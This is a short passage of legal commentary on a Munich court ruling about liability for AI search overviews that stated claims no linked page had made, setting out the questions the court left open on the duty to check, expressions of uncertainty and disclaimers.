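The Munich court also didn't decide whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained, or how to treat an overview that expresses uncertainty. The court noted that the text gave no hint of unreliability, which suggests that describing the evidence might help a provider's case, but a general disclaimer probably wouldn't. An overview that accurately repeats one false page would be a harder case, because the court relied mainly on claims that no linked page had made.
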